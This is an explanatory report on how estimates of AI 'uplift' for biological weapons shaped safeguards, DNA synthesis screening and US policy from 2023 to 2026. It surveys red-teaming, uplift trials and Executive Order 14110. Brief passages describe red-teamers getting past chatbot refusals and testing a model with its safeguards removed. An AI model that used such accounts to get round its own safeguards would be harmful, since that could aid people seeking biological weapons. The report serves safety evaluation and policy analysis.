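# How estimates of AI help with biological weapons changed safeguards and biosecurity policy, 2023 to 2026

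## What biological uplift is and how an estimate of it leads to a decision

Biological uplift is how much more able a person is to make or use a biological weapon with an AI system than without it. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have cited estimates of uplift when restricting chatbot answers, writing rules for synthetic DNA sales and funding biosecurity work. Biology gets more of this attention than most other kinds of misuse. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, the AI developer Anthropic (2025) noted that every safety framework from a leading AI laboratory referred to biological risk. Anthropic said it was concerned because a virus can spread far beyond the first people it infects, and because cheaper laboratory supplies may have reduced some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people.

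The meaning of "uplift" depends on the comparison being made. A chatbot that repeats alarming text from a library book gives little uplift to someone who can borrow the book. Most studies therefore take a person with ordinary internet access as the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines uplift as the marginal gain over public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Other organisations have used the word differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials. The research organisation RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful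 tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. So a reported uplift of, for example, 30% is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared.

Who the AI system helps also matters. In these studies, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, often with at most a basic science degree. For their biology group, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least one college course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in the field. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect the gain to differ between users. A lone novice gains information and help with troubleshooting but still lacks practical laboratory skill. Somebody with basic university biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask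 sharper questions and spot bad answers. A specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. A state laboratory already employs specialists and may gain little in proportion, though a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, experts still disagree about whether AI mainly empowers novices or makes skilled people more efficient. An estimate from a trial with novices does not show how much AI would help other users.

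The risk also depends on the kind of AI system. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished chatbots from what he named biological design tools. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from text, and would mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people. Biological design tools learn from biological data to propose proteins, genes or whole genomes, and would mainly extend what already skilled people can do. Steph Guerra of RAND (2026) similarly treats uplift (lower barriers to acquiring a weapon) and novelty (designs not found in nature) as separate risks. The distinction between the two kinds of system has started to blur, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for users who type in plain English. Still, most of the estimates that companies have acted on concern chatbots and novices.

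### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from question tests, in which a developer gives the model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that others can repeat such tests and compare the results across models and over time. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions within their own areas scored 22.1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts newer models at around 52%.

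Question-and-answer tests can show that a model has knowledge once confined to specialists, and they can show a trend, but they can't show that a person could use the model's answers. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, describes an important gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and capability in a real laboratory. Models also now score so near the top of many tests that a further rise in ability would hardly register. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, gives this as one reason to turn to studies with human participants.

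In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and judge its answers. A virologist can notice that an answer is subtly wrong, or that it contains a practical technique not found in textbooks, and one example of dangerous help is enough to prove that the model can produce it. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but argue that red-teaming cannot show whether access to the model makes a population of non-experts more capable, because it usually has no comparison group. Specialists also know which questions to ask, while a novice might never reach the answer that worried the specialist, or might fail to recognise it among the bad ones.

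Uplift trials compare what people can do with and without an AI system. In the written version, researchers give some participants an AI system and others only the internet, ask everyone to write a plan for a hypothetical attack, and have experts grade the plans. Anthropic ran several such trials, in which participants had up to two days and the AI group used a version of Claude without its safeguards. Participants who used the newest Claude models wrote plans that scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures.

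The Amazon study was much larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The graders did not know which condition each plan came from. In biology, they rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction or better, but the study found no material gain over public tools. A red team without a comparison group could have found the expert-level material but could not have learned that the model added little to what public tools provided.

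Nobody carries out the plan in a trial on paper, so when a grader gives an attack a 7% chance of success, that is an informed guess. Anthropic says its own plan-writing trials leave out access to materials, the person's persistence, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge further. AI may help little with the muscle memory of handling a pipette. It could help more with small adjustments that nobody wrote down but somebody could explain, or with knowledge scattered across several specialties.

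Wet-lab studies test this directly, since participants do physical work at a bench. Researchers avoid dangerous material for legal and safety reasons, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day exercise: get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Anthropic had run a similar test in 2024 with eight people and simple protocols. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet.

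A trial cannot detect help from AI if the control group can already do the task, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish unaided. They add that a wet-lab study can take months to plan and run, by which time developers have often released better models. Trials with novices in 2026 were larger but had the same problem. Even a good wet-lab study measures performance on a harmless stand-in for a few steps of a longer project. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer exercises and laboratory work, which is a reason to be cautious about any single multiplier quoted for "AI uplift".

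### From one step to a whole project

Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1%. An AI system that raises the chance of success at only one step to 90% raises the overall chance to 5.6%, while one that raises it to 60% at every step raises the overall chance to 7.8%. A little help with every step can therefore do more than a lot of help with one, and a test of a single skill would miss most of this broader help.

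A large gain on a single step can still be dangerous. If the success rate of one step doubled from 50% to 100%, the success rate of the whole project would also double, to 6.25%. But a test score is not the success rate of a step. On the virology test, the best model scored about twice as high as the specialists. Suppose that in 100 attempts at one step, ten run into a fault that correct advice would fix. Advice that is right 22% of the time rescues about two of the ten, and advice that is right 44% of the time rescues about four. The step then succeeds 52% of the time instead of 50%, and the project's success rate rises from 3.1% to about 3.3%. The figure of ten is invented, and the true figure can't be worked out from the test.

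The number of people who try matters as much as each person's chance of success. If ten people independently attempt the unaided project, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. If twenty-five people attempt it, the chance is about 55%, roughly the same as for ten people whose chance of success at every step has been raised to 60% by an AI system. Sandbrink pointed out in 2023 that an AI assistant might lead more groups to try just by making the work look achievable, and Guerra counts lower motivational barriers as part of uplift. The trials described above cannot measure this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them to try.

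Real projects can be easier or harder than this model assumes. A person who can try each step twice has a 75% chance of completing each one and about a 24% chance of completing all five, so retrying could raise the odds more than either kind of help in the example. But one step may be nearly impossible for a novice, in which case help with the other four barely changes the overall chance of success.

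### Two burdens of proof

Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability that they set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold as the point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. The definition leaves open how sure a developer has to be, and whether it has to be sure that the model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't.

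Some rules require stronger safeguards only after someone has shown that a model is dangerous. Gupta and colleagues set out an unusually detailed rule of this kind. They count a difference between the groups as material uplift only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least a tenth of the scale used to grade the plans. Both conditions must hold for plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological scenario met these conditions.

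The other kind of rule requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger. Anthropic applied this reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The activation was precautionary and did not amount to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, so citing the safeguards as proof of danger misreads the decision.

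The Los Alamos pilot shows how the two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Four of the ten volunteers completed the exercise at the first attempt, three of them with the AI model. If those four would have succeeded in either group, a random split would still have put three or more of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The result therefore does not demonstrate uplift, and the "shown to be dangerous" rule requires no action. But the result is also consistent with the model tripling a novice's chances, so the "cannot be ruled out" rule requires safeguards.

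A noisy study therefore favours release if a company must act only on proof of danger, and restriction if it must rule danger out. The first rule gives the company little reason to run a bigger trial, whereas under the second it can lift its safeguards only with better evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a significance level of 0.005 before researchers claim a new causal effect, ten times stricter than Amazon's before its correction. This sensibly guards against false discoveries, but under the first rule it would also let more real effects through unnoticed, especially in small trials.

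No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so under a "cannot be ruled out" standard, no evidence is enough to rule out uplift unless the developer says how small an effect it would tolerate. Biologists bear part of the burden, because many of the capabilities in question are also useful for medical research.

### DNA synthesis as a control point

Some safeguards do not involve the AI system at all. Laboratories commonly order made-to-order DNA and RNA from specialised companies, and synthesis screening is the check that a company carries out before it ships. The company compares the order with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. Screening is useful because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Someone must still synthesise it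 and test whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out, and screening applies whether or not the customer used an AI system. In the five-step example, a control that cuts the chance of success at one step from 50% to 5% lowers the chance for the whole project from 3.1% to 0.3%. Even if AI raised the other four steps to 60%, the total would reach only 0.6%. But some DNA can be made without screening. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily, so the remaining firms may not, and benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA in-house. Comparison with known sequences may also miss a new one, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists will not be enough once novel organisms become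 easy to design. DNA synthesis screening became US federal policy in stages between 2024 and 2026.

### Whether an estimate caused a decision

An estimate of uplift and a new safeguard often appear in the same month, but the timing alone is not enough to conclude that the estimate led to the safeguard. Three tests help to check whether it did.

The easiest check is whether the document announcing the decision cites the estimate, but this is also the easiest evidence to read too much into. Officials and companies can cite a study they found after deciding. They can also act on evidence they never cite, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the relevant data is often classified, particularly where it concerns states.

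A measure may already have been under consideration for other reasons, as synthesis screening was. Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that leading companies were already screening orders voluntarily and calling for a regulatory baseline. The industry did not get the idea from estimates of chatbot uplift, though AI may have given governments a reason to act sooner or a stronger argument to present to legislators.

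The most demanding test is whether the decision changed when the estimate changed, and few cases offer enough material to apply it. The Amazon study comes close. The model exceeded the threshold in the radiological scenario, Amazon added training data and updated its content filters for the areas where results had met or approached the threshold, and a repeat test found that the model no longer exceeded it. The response followed the measurement quite closely, although Amazon commissioned the rule, the test and the fix. It would be even stronger evidence that estimates affect decisions if a developer relaxed a safeguard because a better trial found less uplift. That should happen less often under a "cannot be ruled out" rule, because a trial that finds little uplift rarely excludes the danger, and the next model may arrive before the next trial ends.

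## Early warnings and the US executive order, 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave US agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Under its provisions on biology, developers of the largest models would have to give the government the results of any tests of how much those models could help someone make a biological weapon, and scientists with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. Public evidence that AI could give such help was thin at the time, consisting mainly of a classroom exercise, a summary of confidential expert tests, Senate testimony that drew on the same tests, and a preliminary report without its main result. All of it concerned chatbots from 2023, which newer models have far surpassed. These results help explain what officials could have known when they wrote the order, but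 they do not show what AI can do today.

### The evidence before October 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without a scientific background split into three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Within the hour, the chatbots had named viruses that specialists also regard as pandemic threats, pointed to published laboratory methods, and given advice on materials and missing skills. Two groups got past occasional refusals, and the third had none.

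Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. They wrote that the chatbots of the time could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, mainly because the public knew so little about which viruses could cause one. They described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records, and they based the paper on what each group of students reported at the end. They also cautioned that the students had heard experts discuss biological risk earlier in the course, so they may have asked better questions than an ordinary novice.

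Nobody in the exercise did any laboratory work, and there was no comparison group with only the internet. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour. The exercise therefore showed that beginners could quickly get an outline that experts found plausible, but not that they would have done worse with only a search engine or that any of them could have carried out the plan.

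Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model without the monitoring that applied to the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. Such answers were uncommon in most of the areas they studied but common in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risk would become real within two to three years.

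This conclusion relies on a comparison that Anthropic had not yet run. It listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to do. The experts presumably had a good sense of what was available online, but nobody had tested how far people could get on the same task with only a search engine. Anthropic also kept its detailed findings confidential, so outsiders could not tell how often "sometimes" was. Anthropic did act on the findings itself. It found that changes to training and filters on the model's answers reduced the harmful output, and it put both into its public model.

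Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before the company published its summary. He said that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not add appropriate safeguards. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), though Amodei had described a conditional risk and had not predicted that novices would be making weapons by 2026.

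Amodei called the extrapolation "straightforward", but it took a large step from growth in computing power to success at difficult biological tasks. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, those rates imply that effective computing power would grow roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over the period of the forecast. To predict how many difficult biological steps a model would get right, he would also have needed a measured relationship between a model's size and its reliability on those steps, and Anthropic published only the general observation that larger models did better.

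The forecast's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, which roughly fits the forecast. But Anthropic had also made the forecast, and it had not found that AI could fill in every missing piece.

RAND was comparing teams that had a chatbot with teams that had only the internet, a kind of comparison the other projects lacked, but it had not yet reported the result. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, it published preliminary findings in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023). Chatbots could generate concerning text, but the report left the effect on a real attack to future research. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a RAND newsletter sent out the next day, explained that the work was done because attacks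 that had failed for lack of knowledge might succeed if AI supplied it. The final report, *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (2024), found no measurable difference between the two groups of teams.

Another exercise from the same months had similar limits. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023) reports that researchers gave participants a version of Meta's openly available Llama model with its safeguards removed. Within one to three hours, several participants learned that someone with suitable laboratory skills could feasibly obtain a dangerous virus, and one came very close to learning all the steps. A novice would not have those skills. The article doesn't mention a comparison group that used only the internet.

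Some controlled experiments took place out of public view. Rocco Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 that his company, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with AI developers since February and that the work included controlled experiments (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*). Officials may therefore have known more than the public record shows.

### Was the information already public?

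Much of the information that alarmed people in 2023 was already published. The MIT chatbots pointed to published papers, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the existing instructions were detailed enough that people would have little need for a chatbot to explain them. It is therefore possible to accept all the results of the exercise and still doubt that the chatbots added anything. For this reason, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was cautious and urged evaluators to consider the risk from chatbots alongside existing risks.

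Some sceptics also doubt the wider threat, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). They point to the many places where a biological weapons project can fail, and to the lack of major attacks in recent decades despite repeated warnings. More pessimistic analysts point to experiments in which scientists built powerful viruses from commercially available inputs with apparent ease. Their disagreement predates chatbots and is mostly about how hard the practical work is.

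The people who gave the warnings had different replies to the point about public information. Soice and colleagues argued that chatbots bring together expertise from many fields, explain it in terms a beginner can follow, and act as a sounding board for someone doing experiments. They did not claim that the information was secret. Amodei went further and told the Senate that certain steps require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that Anthropic had tested whether AI could supply it.

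Sandbrink called it an open question whether the chatbots of 2023 taught dangerous material better than search engines, but gave reasons to expect that later chatbots would. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can mention something the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink's example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed. One explanation is that the cult's lead scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood something basic about the material he was working with, and a good adviser might have corrected him.

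The best reply to the sceptics is probably that a chatbot can help a novice correct mistakes, but this works only if the chatbot identifies them. In the MIT exercise, the chatbots left out a major obstacle to making one of the viruses they discussed. The instructors knew about the obstacle, but a novice working alone probably would not have. If a chatbot misses the same problems as its user, it can make a bad plan look better than it is.

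Outsiders could not check Amodei's stronger claim, because proving it would have meant publishing the information that Anthropic wanted to withhold. The chatbots in the MIT exercise drew on published science, as anyone could check, so the exercise was easy to dismiss as a demonstration of a good search tool. Only a trial with a comparison group using only the internet could have shown whether chatbots gave people additional help, and no such trial was public by October 2023.

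A government could reasonably tighten DNA screening without any estimate of how much AI helped people make biological weapons, because a check on orders works whether or not the customer used a chatbot. If the instructions were already public, controlling information was largely hopeless, and checking materials was one of the few controls left.

### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made uplift part of its legal definition of "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The first example listed was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.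 A model with such abilities could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Section 4.2 required companies developing these models to report to the government on their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, was to write guidance on how to run the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests had no biological results to report. The section did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

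The drafters used the amount of computation that went into training as a simple interim test of which models to cover. The general threshold was 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required owners to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach the general threshold and less than 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

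The 2023 demonstrations all tested chatbots, so they do not explain the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These models are biological design tools, which raised a different concern. CSET explained that someone might use them to design new pathogens or toxins, or to get around screening and detection. That worry was reasonable, but it was based on what the tools might make possible, and none of the four main pieces of evidence had tested whether they could do these things. The order does not include a reason for making the threshold lower by a factor of a thousand.

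Most of the other biological provisions were in section 4.4, which addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The table lists the order's main biological tasks. Deadlines are counted from the day Biden signed the order unless stated otherwise.

| Section | Who had to act | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Commerce Department | 90 days | Require reports from developers of the largest models |
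| 4.4(a) | Defense Department | 120 days | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity |
| 4.4(a) | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days | Evaluate how AI could help people make these weapons, and recommend rules for AI models |
| 4.4(b) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 180 days | Write a framework for DNA and RNA synthesis screening |
| 4.4(b) | Agencies that fund life-sciences research | 180 days after the framework | Make buying from companies that follow the framework a condition of funding |
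| 4.1 | NIST and the Department of Energy | 270 days | Develop guidance and tools for testing dangerous capabilities, including biological ones |
| 4.7 | Federal Chief Data Officer Council | 270 days | Write guidelines for checking whether federal data could help someone make a weapon |

The executive order gave Homeland Security until late April 2024 to evaluate the risk from AI, and gave the White House science office the same deadline to write the screening framework. The framework was therefore due whatever the evaluation found. For AI models, however, the order asked for studies and recommendations first and left any further regulation for later.

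The studies were fairly open-ended, which suggests that the government had not decided how large the risk was. The Defense Department was to ask the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them. The Academies were also to consider whether biological datasets that the government owned or funded should be used to train AI models. Homeland Security had to weigh both AI's dangers and its usefulness in countering these threats.

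The executive order aimed to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, a risk "which could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area". Its plan for screening purchases was firmer than this assessment of the risk. The screening framework would cover both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them, and would include a process for reporting suspicious activity. The Department of Homeland Security would test how well the screening worked and report on it every year.

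Under the order, recipients of federal research grants would have to buy DNA from companies that followed the framework, so companies that wanted their business would have to follow it too. Other DNA companies were not required to screen. CSET expected the rule to reach most biological research but pointed out that it would not affect a lone attacker without federal funding. The 2023 warnings were largely about such attackers. The rule could still hinder them if a company that adopted screening to keep its university customers then applied it to everyone. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a think tank, told Science|Business that the rules would probably influence companies outside the US as well, because the US funds so much life-sciences research. But an attacker could still look for a supplier that did not screen because it didn't want federally funded customers.

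### The older campaign for DNA screening

According to Soice and colleagues, experts had recognized the importance of universal screening of DNA orders since 2006. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, was among those who had long recommended mandatory checks on both sequences and customers, according to CSET. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services published a screening framework for DNA companies, but it was voluntary.

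Most of the gene synthesis industry had voluntarily committed to screening orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of US, European and Chinese companies whose members shared a common database. Nobody could force the remaining companies to screen.

In 2017, researchers in the US and Canada revealed that they had reconstructed an extinct animal virus from DNA they had ordered by mail. This raised the question of whether someone could do the same with a related human virus. The researchers did not use a chatbot, and because they were specialists, their work was little evidence of what novices could do.

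The Department of Health and Human Services revised its guidance in 2023 to recommend that screening also cover benchtop synthesizers. The guidance was still voluntary, so that year the White House ordered agencies to make research funding conditional on following a new framework. It told the framework's drafters to incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate, which meant that the main change was the funding incentive to comply.

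The older campaign for DNA screening overlapped with the new warnings about AI. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise, belonged to the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on DNA screening. In 2022 he had published a paper on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. The MIT paper recommended universal DNA screening, independent testing of chatbots before release, and removing the most dangerous publications from their training data. Esvelt already wanted mandatory screening, and the exercise gave him a new argument for it. That does not make the exercise wrong, but it does mean that the AI evidence and the screening campaign were not independent sources of pressure on the White House.

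### Who helped to write the order

Published accounts cover who helped write the order in more detail than what persuaded them, and most of the attention has gone to RAND. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains most of the biological provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott (2023) had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

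RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order. That is compatible with Politico's account, which concerned other RAND staff. Cruz's letter is partisan and presents AI safety testing as a route to censorship, so it is more useful for the reporting it collects from others than for its own conclusions.

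Critics have focused on money and personal connections. Cruz noted that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that the charity Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working at the White House in 2021 and 2022, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy was funding almost all of CSET's work at the time. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. CSET, which analysed the order favourably, also has a stake in this history because Matheny was its founding director.

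These connections could explain how an idea got into the text, but not why the drafters believed it. People who already took biological risk seriously may have joined organisations that shared their view, and funders may have supported them for the same reason. The timing suggests that the concern came before most of the evidence. Amodei noted in his testimony that Matheny had raised similar worries in the Senate on 8 March 2023, three months before the MIT paper and seven months before RAND's preliminary report. RAND's study had not publicly shown any effect of chatbots on attack planning when Biden signed the order, so if RAND staff did push for the biological provisions, they were not relying on a published RAND finding of uplift.

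Private briefings may have been more persuasive than papers. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". This is his own account, given while he was arguing for regulation. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes another briefing, in which Casagrande brought White House officials a box of test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he had got the recipe from a chatbot.

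Casagrande is a biochemist and a former United Nations weapons inspector, so his success with the chatbot did not show what a novice could do with it. Officials probably remembered the briefing, but it could have influenced the order only if it took place before October 2023.

### What concern about AI added

The order's biological provisions cite no study, test score or trial. Officials may still have considered such evidence, but the text alone doesn't connect any particular estimate to any particular rule. In a set of questions and answers that accompanied the order, quoted by Science|Business, the White House cautiously described screening as a way to manage risks "potentially made worse by AI".

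AI seems to have created the opportunity for stronger DNA screening rules and added some urgency. Experts had asked for such rules for years without getting them. The White House might have linked screening to research funding anyway, especially after the Covid-19 pandemic. But the federal government had relied on voluntary guidance since 2010, and it changed that approach in an executive order on AI. General worry about AI plausibly led to the change, while the size of any measured uplift probably mattered little.

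The reporting requirement depended much more on concern about AI, because nobody would ask a company for biological red-team results unless they thought its model might help someone make a weapon. It also resembled Anthropic's proposals. In July, Amodei recommended mandatory safety tests for new models, with biology among the top priorities, and more money for NIST to develop the science of testing. His recommendations did not mention DNA screening. The order gave NIST a central role in testing and required companies to share their results, but it did not require them to pass a test before release.

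Even here, the testimony may not have been the cause. On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei spoke, the White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, which included testing for biosecurity risks. Anthropic was one of the seven and had already been doing its expert testing for months. The testimony could have strengthened a plan that officials already had, or the same private findings could have influenced both the testimony and the plan. The order is closer to Amodei's argument where it requires the Department of Energy's testing tools to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. Officials were evidently preparing for future models as well as existing ones. For the same reason, someone could take the 2023 warnings seriously while agreeing that the measured effects of existing models were small.

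On the day Biden signed the order, the NTI published its own report on AI and biology, based on interviews with more than 30 experts from universities and industry. According to Science|Business, the experts disagreed about how dangerous the various AI tools were and which was the riskiest. Expert opinion would therefore have supported either caution or delay, but the report still recommended better DNA screening. People who disagreed about AI could agree on screening, which probably made it the easiest biological measure to adopt.

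The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Trump administration revoked the order and cast doubt on the screening policy that had followed in 2024. It is therefore impossible to say whether the order's policy would have changed with the evidence. The revocation came with a new president and should not be read as a response to the studies that had by then found small effects.

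## Studies that found small effects, 2024 to early 2025

In January 2024, three months after Biden signed the executive order, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial with the comparison group that the public evidence of 2023 had lacked. In RAND's final report, Mouton and colleagues compared teams that planned an attack on paper. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared individuals who researched separate steps of making a biological threat. Meta added a third trial in July in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of models whose weights it released to the public. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.)

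| Study | Participants | Comparison | Scale | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 12 teams of three | 8 teams with a chatbot and the internet, 4 with only the internet | 1 to 9, for the viability of a plan | 0.22 points lower |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Half of each group with GPT-4 and the internet, half with only the internet | 1 to 10, for the accuracy of answers | 0.88 points higher for experts, 0.25 for students |
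| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta) | Teams of two, number not given | Llama 3 and the internet, or only the internet | Combined expert scores for four stages of an attack | No significant gain, size not given |

None of the three studies reported a statistically significant gain over using the internet alone. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023, and Llama 3. Later models have scored much higher on tests of biological knowledge, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

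### RAND's planning exercise

RAND asked researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. Teams were supposed to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew chatbots well. They had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours.

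Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. RAND combined each plan's biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which makes sense for a project that fails if either part fails. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would score 3, compared with an ordinary average of 5.

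Plans from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Teams with one of the chatbots scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored somewhat lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the range RAND labelled "satisfactory".

Refusals may explain part of this result. RAND tested the chatbots only with their safeguards on. In the logs, one chatbot refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The other refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers. If the chatbots didn't help because they refused questions, that is a reason to keep the safeguards, but we can infer little from the study about models without them.

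The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. RAND ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or chatbots, and they wrote the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third was highly experienced with chatbots but had no background in biology or operations, and it wrote the best plan, which scored 5.24. RAND credited that team's biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. The winning plan was only slightly ahead of the next-best, which scored 5.11. Only four experts graded the winning plan, and it did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

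### How large an effect RAND could have detected
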